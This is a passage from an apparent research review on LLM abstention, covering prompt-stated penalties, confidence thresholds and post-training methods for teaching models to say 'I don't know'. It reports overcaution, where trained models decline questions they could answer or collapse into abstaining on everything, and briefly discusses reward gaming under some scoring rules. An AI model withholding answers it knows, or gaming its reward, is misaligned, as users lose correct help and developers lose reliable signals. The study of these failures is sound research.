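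Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that the penalty for a wrong answer had little effect on how often models declined to answer or on the confidence they stated. Their test, RiskEval, gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. But the prompts with and without this instruction also told the model to "provide your best answer", which conflicts with abstaining.

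### Offering abstention matters more than the price of an error

Moon separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. The 12 main models came from the four open families in which Moon had studied preference optimisation, with three successive post-training stages from each family. They answered 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects. Some prompts stated Kalai and colleagues' rule and others stated none. Moon then ran each prompt again with one more line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

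Each cell gives the percentage of questions the model declined, first without the extra line and then with it. The last two rows show larger models that Moon tested separately.

| | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 models | 4 → 54 | 24 → 93 | 20 → 91 | 19 → 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 12 → 58 | 80 → 97 | 70 → 97 | 68 → 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 2 → 23 | 8 → 82 | 4 → 76 | 3 → 78 |
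| Qwen3-14B | 7 → 42 | 19 → 63 | 17 → 66 | 19 → 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 → 18 | 17 → 38 | 16 → 40 | 14 → 41 |

At the 75% threshold, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The line had a large effect even when the prompt stated no rule and so gave no reason to think that errors would be penalized.

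With the line, the models already declined 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, so abstention could rise by only about 7 points. Without the line, it could have risen much more, but it was 5.5 points lower at the 90% threshold than at the 50% one. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 could have abstained more even with the line, but their abstention rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

Many individual decisions were inconsistent too. Without the line, across five thresholds from 50% to 99%, the 12 models made decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions that didn't fit any fixed estimate of the chance of being right, such as declining at 75% but answering at 90%. For one model the figure was 40%. The experiment can't rule out that the stated threshold changed a model's estimate, but a model whose estimate changed for that reason would still not be following the rule.

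The wording of the rule affected abstention more than the threshold it set. At a threshold of 75%, average abstention ranged from 10% to 35% depending on how the rule was phrased. A request to keep the reply to a few words lowered the rate to 9%, while a line that permitted "I don't know" without mentioning a threshold produced a rate of 55%. Moon cites two other 2026 studies with similar results. Ling and colleagues found that adding an "Unknown" option inflated abstention on true-or-false questions, and Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

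Permission to abstain can by itself make a model decline most questions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of PopQA questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. If a prompt both offers abstention and states a penalty, an evaluator who sees only a similar rise in abstention could easily attribute it to the penalty.

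### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon tested this by supplying an estimate. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct (70%, for example), and the scoring rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain.

Moon scored the models' response to the threshold from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following the rule exactly). The 12 models averaged 0.037. A gradual response scores below 1 even if it is centred in the right place, but one example, a moderately gentle curve, would still score 0.22. The models therefore barely used the threshold, even when they didn't have to estimate anything.

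The result is clearest for the OLMo 3 models, which relied almost entirely on the supplied probability. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 models weighted their own P(True) for the answer about as heavily as the supplied probability, so they may have been applying the threshold to a different number.

When Moon removed the question and the answer, leaving only the probability and the rule, the average score rose to 0.18. The three Tulu 3 models scored between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with between 0.03 and 0.05 when their own answer was present. They could compare a probability with a threshold to some extent, but mostly lost that ability when they had an answer to give.

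Moon reports a similar pattern in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), in which Wu and colleagues told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximised their score. They were better at choosing whether to answer or refuse when the researchers posed that decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

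When given a probability, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 on a test of 20 questions, much better than the smaller models. Yet the abstention of these two models hardly changed when they had to judge their own answers. A model can therefore be able to apply a threshold and still not do so when answering questions.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model has an estimate but doesn't apply the threshold, a separate program can apply it. Moon measured P(True) for the answers each model gave when told never to abstain. Raw P(True) is not a dependable probability, so Moon recalibrated it, using answers already marked right or wrong to convert each score into the usual accuracy of answers with that score. The program then released an answer only if the converted score exceeded the threshold.

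The table compares the models' own decisions, made with the "I abstain" line, to the program's. All figures are averages over the 12 models. Points are per 100 questions, and an abstention earns a fraction of a point equal to the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered: model → program | Correct, of answers given: model → program | Points above always abstaining: model → program | Points with perfect selection |
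|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% → 46% | 82% → 71% | 2.5 → 9.2 | 23.7 |
| 75% | 9% → 17% | 84% → 82% | 0.8 → 1.2 | 11.9 |
| 90% | 8% → 4% | 81% → 89% | −0.5 → 0.1 | 4.7 |

The program had a clear advantage at the 50% threshold. At 75% the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 90% both methods scored within a point of what always abstaining would score.

The models had chosen fairly well which questions to answer. When they had to answer everything, they were right on 35–61% of questions, but over 80% of the few answers they gave with the "I abstain" line were correct. Moon found no clear sign that using P(True) to choose the same number of answers would have worked better. The models' main fault at the 50% threshold was answering far too few questions. When Moon made a similar comparison without the "I abstain" line, the result depended on the model and on which program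 graded the replies.

The program did much worse when its conversion was based on a different set of questions. With a conversion based on TriviaQA, it answered 29% of PopQA questions at the 75% threshold. It scored lower than it would have by always abstaining, and 7.1 points per 100 questions lower than the models' own decisions. Presumably, the same P(True) score corresponds to lower accuracy on PopQA's more obscure subjects. With a conversion based on PopQA, the program was cautious on TriviaQA. It still beat the models' own decisions by 10.4 points at the 50% threshold, but there was no clear difference at 75%.

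P(True) can therefore rank a model's answers usefully without being a stable enough probability to compare with a threshold. To use one, a developer would also need marked answers to questions like those users will ask. For OLMo 3, 100 marked questions were too few to beat always abstaining at the 75% threshold, but 200 were enough.

Wang and colleagues applied the same remedy to the models' stated confidence. They scaled scores so that always abstaining earned 0 and giving only wrong answers earned nearly −1. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini would have scored −0.09 instead of −0.54 if it had abstained whenever its stated confidence was too low to justify answering. All ten models would have improved, but none would have reached 0. Most answers on this exam were wrong, so withholding answers at random would also have raised scores.

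The models' stated confidence was also far too high. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 89%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points. A model that states 95% confidence in answers that are mostly wrong will lose heavily at a penalty of 10, even if it follows the rule perfectly. On these questions, the models' confidence estimates were faulty, and so were their decisions about whether to answer.

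### Models that follow a threshold part of the way

In the last phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma a confidence threshold without stating any penalty for wrong answers. They instructed each model to choose one of four options, silently rate how likely it was to be correct, and output that option only if the rating was above the threshold. Otherwise, the model was to output "5", which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. They ran the same 1,000 questions at thresholds from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points.

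All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, though Gemma did so only after a change of wording. In GPT-4o, the threshold and the confidence measured in the first phase had about equally large effects on the decision to abstain. Since the rule is to compare those two numbers, this is much better evidence that GPT-4o followed it than a high abstention rate would be.

The models still didn't compare them correctly. If a model is 80% confident in an answer, it should answer until the threshold reaches 80%. The fitted curves put the point at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 76% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 46% for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, the point was approximately

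threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 98

with both in percentage points. At 60% confidence, this puts the point near a threshold of 10%. GPT-4o was therefore very cautious about moderately doubtful answers, which helps explain why, as Moon notes, it abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

DeepSeek came closest to the correct point, but its behaviour changed only gradually around it. The fitted curve implies that when DeepSeek is 80% confident in an answer, it would abstain about 34% of the time at a 50% threshold and 59% at a 90% threshold. Stricter thresholds also did little to improve the remaining answers. Each 10-point increase in the threshold made GPT-4o's answers only about 1.1 points more accurate.

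Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% when given the prompt used for the other models. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of that prompt, 13 of which produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%. They used the one that produced the most abstention. Gemma's results therefore show that it can respond to a threshold, but not that it would do so with a prompt that hadn't been selected this way.

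Zong and colleagues told models they would score 1 point for a correct answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence and listed five principles, including one against making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess to see whether it had withheld an error or a correct answer. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

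| | Answered | Wrong, of answers given | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | about 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Outside threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its errors and 19% of its correct answers. Random abstention would have withheld equal shares of both. With only permission to abstain, the model withheld more errors but also more than half of its correct answers. A program ranking the answers by stated confidence would have chosen slightly better than the model did (last row). On the other two models tested, though, announcing the payoffs had a larger advantage over the alternatives.

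However, GPT-5 mini still answered too often for the announced payoffs. The figures imply that it averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining. It chose well which questions to skip, but it was right on only 64.5% of those it answered, below the 70% needed for answering to score as well as abstaining.

Tests of the separate parts of the prompt showed that the reward for abstaining had the most influence, and that asking for confidence kept models from abstaining indiscriminately. Moon interprets Zong and colleagues' results to mean that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. That would fit the small effect of the threshold in Moon's experiment, where the threshold was also the reward for abstaining.

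### Why the results differ

Larger models seem to follow thresholds better. Moon tested the final versions of the four open families on questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revision of SimpleQA, using Kalai and colleagues' rule. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, both these models and the leading models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, but only the leading models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. In three families, a larger version also responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability.

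Size can't explain all the differences. A model from DeepSeek's V3 family followed Kumaran and colleagues' thresholds fairly closely, while DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly reacted to Wang and colleagues' penalties. The prompts also differed in the reward for abstaining, which was partial credit in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, 0.4 points in Zong and colleagues', expert advice in Kumaran and colleagues', and nothing in Wang and colleagues'. An error penalty and a reward for abstaining can create identical incentives, so a model that maximised its score would treat them alike. In a small check, Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with either wording, but their sample wording for a penalty also stated the threshold. With Wang and colleagues' prompt, the model had to work out for itself that a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of about 91%.

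The type of question probably matters as well. A model may notice more easily that it can't recall an award winner than that it has made a mistake in a long scientific argument. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, it made the best choice between answering and declining, given its stated confidence, on only 26% of questions. Reasoning training, which reduced abstention in *AbstentionBench*, may contribute to this. None of these experiments varied model size, wording and question type together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

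### What a failure to follow the penalty reveals

Neither explanation alone predicts these failures. A model that could estimate its chance of being correct, and guessed only to score points, would have raised its threshold when the prompt did. A model that lacked only that estimate would have abstained whether or not its answer was correct, and would have followed the rule once the prompt supplied the probability. Moon's small models abstained selectively but ignored the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability. The leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test adjusted in the right direction but still answered too often, which could come from inflated estimates, a threshold only partly applied, or both.

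A low score under a stated penalty therefore doesn't show what is wrong with the model. Moon recommends that evaluators report how often a model abstains, how its decisions change with the threshold, and how the questions it chooses to answer compare with those chosen by another method that answers the same number. A model that abstains often, but at the same rate for every threshold, needs a different fix from one that follows the threshold but whose confidence estimates are 30 points too high.

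Incentives could still explain guessing even if models don't weigh the payoffs of each question. Training that rewarded only correct answers could leave a habit of guessing that persists whatever the prompt says about scoring, because no reward in that training depended on a penalty stated in the prompt. The prompting experiments can't refute this explanation, since they leave the model's training unchanged, but they do count against the simpler idea that models would stop guessing if told the rules. Testing the explanation requires training models on prompts in which the penalty varies and affects the reward.

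## How are models trained to say they do not know, and what goes wrong?

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer did not make most of them apply a threshold, so researchers have tried to teach abstention during post-training. They can give a model examples of abstaining to copy, or let it write its own replies and reward it more for abstaining than for being wrong. Both approaches reduce hallucinations but also tend to make models withhold answers they would have got right. A model trained with rewards can stop answering altogether.

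### Copying "I don't know"

An early method, *R-Tuning* (2023), fine-tuned Llama models on questions sorted by whether the model could answer them. Its main version kept the correct answer to every question and added a statement of how certain the model was. Another version, which later papers usually test, replaced the answer with a refusal if the model couldn't answer the question.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a training set by asking a model each question 256 times. If every reply was wrong, they trained the model to answer "I don't know". This avoids the problem Schulman raised, that the person writing the answers can't see what the model knows. But it can also train the model to answer questions it almost always gets wrong. If a model gets a question right only 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 replies is correct, and the model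 then learns to answer it.

The trained models were still too cautious. On average across four sets of factual questions, training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but it also reduced correct answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. The caution can also spread to other kinds of question. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in a similar way on NaturalQuestions, then gave it multiple-choice science questions. It had answered 82% of these correctly before the training but declined to answer 88% afterwards.

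In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) counted the correct answers that this training loses. They trained Gemma 2 9B to abstain on questions it had got wrong. The model then declined to answer 29% of the questions in a trivia test, though it had answered nearly half of the declined questions correctly before the training.

Their alternative trains the model on examples of a checking procedure. The model answers, writes a related question, answers that separately, returns to the original question, and abstains if its first and last answers conflict. After this training, Gemma got 70.5% of the questions right and 6.6% wrong, compared with 64.3% and 6.9% after training on "I don't know" labels. Some of the examples contain a false first answer, which the model could learn as a fact. When the researchers stopped training the model to produce these false answers, correct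 answers rose to 74.3%, but wrong ones also rose, to 9.7%.

### Rewarding abstention above error

Wei and colleagues' method uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Gao and colleagues also used for their correct-only rewards. It scores each reply against a group of replies to the same question:

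advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. In the earlier group of eight replies (two correct, four wrong and two abstentions), accuracy-only scoring discouraged wrong answers and abstentions equally. When correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers each get a different reward, the advantage is +1.51 for a correct answer, +0.30 for an abstention and −0.90 for a wrong answer, so training makes abstentions more likely and wrong answers less likely.

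On CRAG, a set of factual questions, this training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its correct answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. When Wei and colleagues gave abstentions the same reward as wrong answers, abstention fell to nearly zero.

### How normalisation hides the size of a reward

Suppose that six of the eight replies are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantage of abstaining is 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73. A developer worried about excessive caution might lower the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.9, just above the −1 for an error. Every distance from the average then shrinks to a tenth, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantage is still +1.73.

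| Advantage of abstaining | Abstention reward 0 | Abstention reward −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Six wrong, two abstentions | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Two correct, four wrong, two abstentions | +0.30 | −0.50 |

The size of the abstention reward therefore matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer. Gao and colleagues found that, among the groups that affect abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common early in training. Accuracy dropped early in all their runs with the three rewards. With a batch size of 64, Llama soon abstained on every question. Every reply in a group then had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

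Pan and colleagues tried making the reward for abstaining depend on the question. If a share p̂ of the answers in a group was correct, they set the reward to 1 − 2p̂, which is high for hard questions and negative for easy ones. But this changes the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, which weakens the advantage of a rare correct answer to a hard question. They therefore calculated the advantages from the three ordinary rewards, then added 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of abstaining.

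The correction protects correct answers, but training still favors abstaining when none of the answers is correct. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, p̂ is zero, so the correction raises the advantage of abstaining from +1.73 to +2.73. After a single run of 20 training steps, the method had better abstention scores than the three rewards alone on 17 of 31 test sets. A weaker version of the correction did worse than no correction, which suggests that some of these differences are due to chance.

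Other versions of the algorithm subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward matters again. In the group with no correct answers, the advantage of abstaining is +0.75 when abstaining earns a reward of 0, but only +0.075 when it earns −0.9. A model trained this way can still stop answering.

### Why a model can stop answering questions it gets right

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this happens. Reinforcement learning usually includes an anchor, a penalty for drifting from the original model, and developers expect it to prevent extreme changes. Let P be the probability that the model answers a question and v the same quantity as log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). For a single question, training changes v at the rate

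P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where m is the average score from answering, v₀ is the original value of v, and β is the strength of the anchor. The first factor multiplies both the push from the reward and the pull from the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The anchor therefore loses its force in the situation where the model most needs it.

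This does harm mainly because questions share the network's parameters. If each question had its own v, v would settle at a high value for questions worth answering and a low value for the others. Suppose the model gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 4.5. Answering earns 0.45 points on average for the first kind and loses 3.4 for the second. Becoming less willing to answer in general therefore improves the model's score, so it stops answering both kinds. By the time the bad questions no longer dominate, P is close to zero and learning is extremely slow.

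A developer watching the average reward might not notice the problem, because in this example the reward would rise steadily from about −1.5 towards zero as the model stopped answering.

Che and colleagues tested the account on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions. They restricted the first word of each reply to one of two options, answering or refusing, so that they could measure P, the probability of answering, exactly. On 500 held-out questions that the model usually got right, the median P fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. The model still got 94–97% of these questions right when forced to answer, so it had not lost the knowledge.

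A control experiment removed the reward signal from the questions the model usually got wrong and left everything else unchanged. The median P stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then began answering again, so the collapse is not always permanent.

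Normalisation causes a further problem once answers are rare. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. A correct answer in its place would have an advantage of +2.65, so the model learns as if every penalty were 1. With a penalty of 4.5, the confidence threshold for answering should be 82%, but it falls to 50%.

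Che and colleagues chose training questions on which answering everything loses points, a condition their theory requires. They suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided a collapse because Wei and colleagues used a penalty of only 1 and training questions that may not have met this condition. This explanation is only partly convincing, because without retrieved documents, both of Wei and colleagues' models gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG before training, so the condition seems to have been met there. The difference may instead come from how free-form refusals work, which Che and colleagues did not test.

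### One model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each of several penalties for wrong answers, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The task was logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The model trained with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The models trained with penalties of 1, 2 or 5 got less than 2% wrong, and abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

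Higher penalties caused problems. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

Che and colleagues' condition fits this pattern. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right. At that accuracy, answering everything earns about 0.04 points per puzzle with a penalty of 5, but loses 0.76 with a penalty of 10 and 2.36 with a penalty of 20. The comparison is rough, because the models were less accurate early in training. The recovery at a penalty of 10 also makes sense, because even at 97% abstention the model would have answered about 40 easy puzzles in each training step, which left some correct answers to reinforce.

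Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics.

| Training penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lost less than one correct answer per 100 problems. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 errors but lost 19 correct answers, which is still worthwhile if an error really deserves a 10-point penalty. The model trained with a penalty of 1 also scored best under penalties of 2 and 5, by about a point per 100 problems, so the models were less specialised than you would expect from their training.

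At a penalty of 10, answering every problem would have lost points here too, yet the model settled at abstaining on 34% of them and did not collapse into abstaining on all of them. So a model does not always collapse when answering everything loses points. This fits Che and colleagues' view that collapse also depends on how questions share the decision to answer.

Mohamadi and colleagues also combined the models by giving each problem first to the most cautious one and passing it to the next whenever a model abstained. When they left out the model trained at zero penalty, this sequence got 88.5% of the mathematics problems right and 6.9% wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong on its own, so combining the models added little.

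### Training one model to follow any threshold

A developer would rather have one model that adjusts to the penalty in the prompt than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by choosing the penalty at random for each mathematics problem, stating it in the prompt and applying it in the reward. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise in the reward during training.

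In this experiment, the training penalty depended on the prompt, but the model still responded weakly to it. This bears on the idea that models ignore stated penalties only because their training penalties never depended on the prompt. However, the experiment covers one small model and one training method, and the model's earlier training had rewarded only correct answers.

Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples instead of using rewards. For 2,276 trivia questions, Moon used P(True) to estimate how likely the model's answer was to be correct. In some training examples, the prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, and the model answered only if the estimate was above it. In others, the prompt stated no threshold or told the model never to abstain, and the model always answered.

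| Stated threshold | 30% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The model answered fewer questions at the 30% threshold, which was not used in training, than at 50%. If it had followed the rule, it would have answered more questions at 30% than at any other threshold. The training data may partly explain this, because almost all the examples at the 90% threshold were "I don't know" and only 3.3% contained an answer.

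The habit also depended on how the prompt was worded. At the 75% threshold, adding a request for a reply of a few words raised the share of questions answered from 1% to 93–94%. When Moon stated the rule as a points penalty, the model answered 32–42% of questions and did not abstain more often as the penalty rose.

The model chose questions better than a policy based on their surface features. But it chose no better than a policy based on how often other models got each question right, or than a version trained on another model's estimates. Moon therefore calls what it learned a difficulty prior, meaning a sense of which questions are hard for models in general rather than which ones it would get wrong itself.

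A later version, trained at four thresholds, behaved more sensibly. It answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost never answered a question that it had declined at a lower threshold. At 75%, it still scored no better than it would have by always abstaining. The line about brevity again raised the share of questions answered to 93%. This version also had 50% more training examples, which may explain some of the improvement.

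The original method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the 75% threshold, which it had not seen in training and where each error lost 3 points, the trained model scored 8.8 points per 100 questions, compared with −5.4 before training and 0 for always abstaining. The model also made better choices when trained on its own estimates than when trained on another model's, which suggests that it had learned something about its own knowledge. Moon ran this experiment only once, on 500 questions.

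### Rewards that depend on what the model can answer

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, uses the group of replies to estimate whether the model can answer a question. If at least one reply is correct, correct answers get a reward of +1, while abstentions and wrong answers get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1.

This reward penalises abstaining on questions the model can sometimes answer, but it doesn't remove the trap. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention still has an advantage of +1.73. Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, they reward only correct answers on half of the questions, so groups without a correct answer on those questions don't push the model towards or away from abstaining. In the second, they use the new reward for all questions.

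Gao and colleagues compared the methods on NaturalQuestions. Each cell gives the percentage of questions that were correct, wrong and abstained.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Copying "I don't know" labels | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 9.3 / 3.3 / 87.4 |
| Three rewards | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

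KARL was the only one of these methods that increased correct answers while reducing wrong ones. But it left more errors than the three rewards did, so which method is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 1 per error, KARL scores higher for Llama, at 26 points against 23, but lower for Qwen, at 2 points against 7.

The first stage can also have the opposite effect and stop a model from abstaining at all. This happened to Llama when Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers on all the questions in that stage. The second stage could not reverse it, and Llama finished with 55.5% correct, 44.5% wrong and no abstentions. The second stage would have rewarded "I don't know", but reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model writes, and Llama no longer wrote that one.

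*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar estimate based on 16 replies and adds a reward for self-assessment. The model reasons, drafts an answer, writes whether it judges the draft reliable, and then answers or abstains. The judgement earns +1 if it matches the draft's correctness and −1 if it doesn't. On competition mathematics, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered every problem and got 49.8% right. Qwen trained this way answered 83.5% of the problems and got 61.0% of those right, so it still gave a wrong answer to about a third of all the problems.

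Part of the explanation may be that both methods set a very low bar for counting a question as known. A model that answers a question correctly only 10% of the time has an 81% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries, which is enough for the question to count as known. The part of Huang and colleagues' reward that concerns abstention then gives −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Training can raise the model's 10% success rate by reinforcing correct answers, but when it doesn't, the reward encourages guessing.

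### Rewarding confidence instead of abstention

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, which is lowest on average when q equals the true probability of being correct. A model cannot raise its average reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. That answer has a Brier score of zero, but its total reward is also zero, whereas an answer with probability p of being correct, given with q = p, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. For a 60% answer, that is 0.36. With a logarithmic penalty, a deliberate error could earn more than a sincere answer, because a 50% answer given with 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

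Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that combine several facts, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with a reward for correct answers only and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy differed by less than a point. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.69. However, the model trained only for correctness already assigned probabilities to its own answers that had an AUROC of 0.72, so much of the gain may come from reporting a signal that already existed. On six other sets of questions, the confidence gap was 0.21, about half that of the original model but still far from good calibration.

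Che and colleagues recommend this kind of training to fix the collapse. The model never abstains during training, and a separate program applies the threshold afterwards. Every reply therefore includes a confidence, which training corrects more strongly the further it is from the truth. They also give correctness twice the weight of the Brier score. With equal weights, the average reward is p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This barely rises as p increases from zero, so the model gains little reward for improving on its hardest questions.

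With this approach, Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model ended the run answering 98% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy was 94%. But they used a trained probe to read the model's confidence from its activations, so they have not shown that the model would state that confidence in words.

Mohamadi and colleagues found the reverse ranking on mathematics. Whenever errors carried a penalty, their models trained to abstain scored higher than a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward plus an outside threshold, especially when the penalty was high. Training models directly to abstain can therefore work better when the training doesn't collapse.

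Training a model to state its confidence can also fail. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to state the estimates based on P(True), and in two of three runs it gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of its answers. This was close to its average accuracy, since it got roughly a third of the questions right, but no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones when nearly all had the same confidence. Qwen2.5-7B learned to give 14 different confidence values, and applying a 75% threshold to them outside the model scored 7.4 points per 100 questions, about as well as the version Moon had trained to abstain.

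## Does rewarding abstention improve self-knowledge or only reduce answering?

Most training that rewards "I don't know" reduces hallucinations, but so would replacing answers with "I don't know" at random. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two models. One answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, so it hallucinates on 0.05% of all questions. The other answers 80% with 90% accuracy, so it hallucinates on 8%. But the second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only its most confident answers, so the hallucination rates don't show which model is better at recognising its errors.

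Fairer comparisons suggest that training that rewards abstention often does more than make models answer less often. But most of the additional gain seems to be better answers and better use of a signal the models already had.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues compare the risks of two methods only when both answer the same share of questions. A program that ranks answers by confidence can answer any share, because raising its cut-off withholds more answers. A model trained to abstain answers a fixed share, so they adjust the program's cut-off to match it.

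At equal coverage, one method can have a lower risk than another for only two reasons: it corrected more wrong answers, or it withheld more of them. The following equation separates the two exactly:

risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the share of the model's original answers that were wrong, and c is the coverage. A is the number of errors corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. D is the share of unanswered questions that the model originally answered wrongly.

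Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, then withholds 20 of its answers.

| | Wrong, of the 20 withheld | Other errors corrected | Wrong, of the 80 given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds at random | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40% |
| Withholds mostly errors | 17 | 0 | 23 | 28.75% |
| Withholds mostly errors and corrects others | 17 | 5 | 18 | 22.5% |

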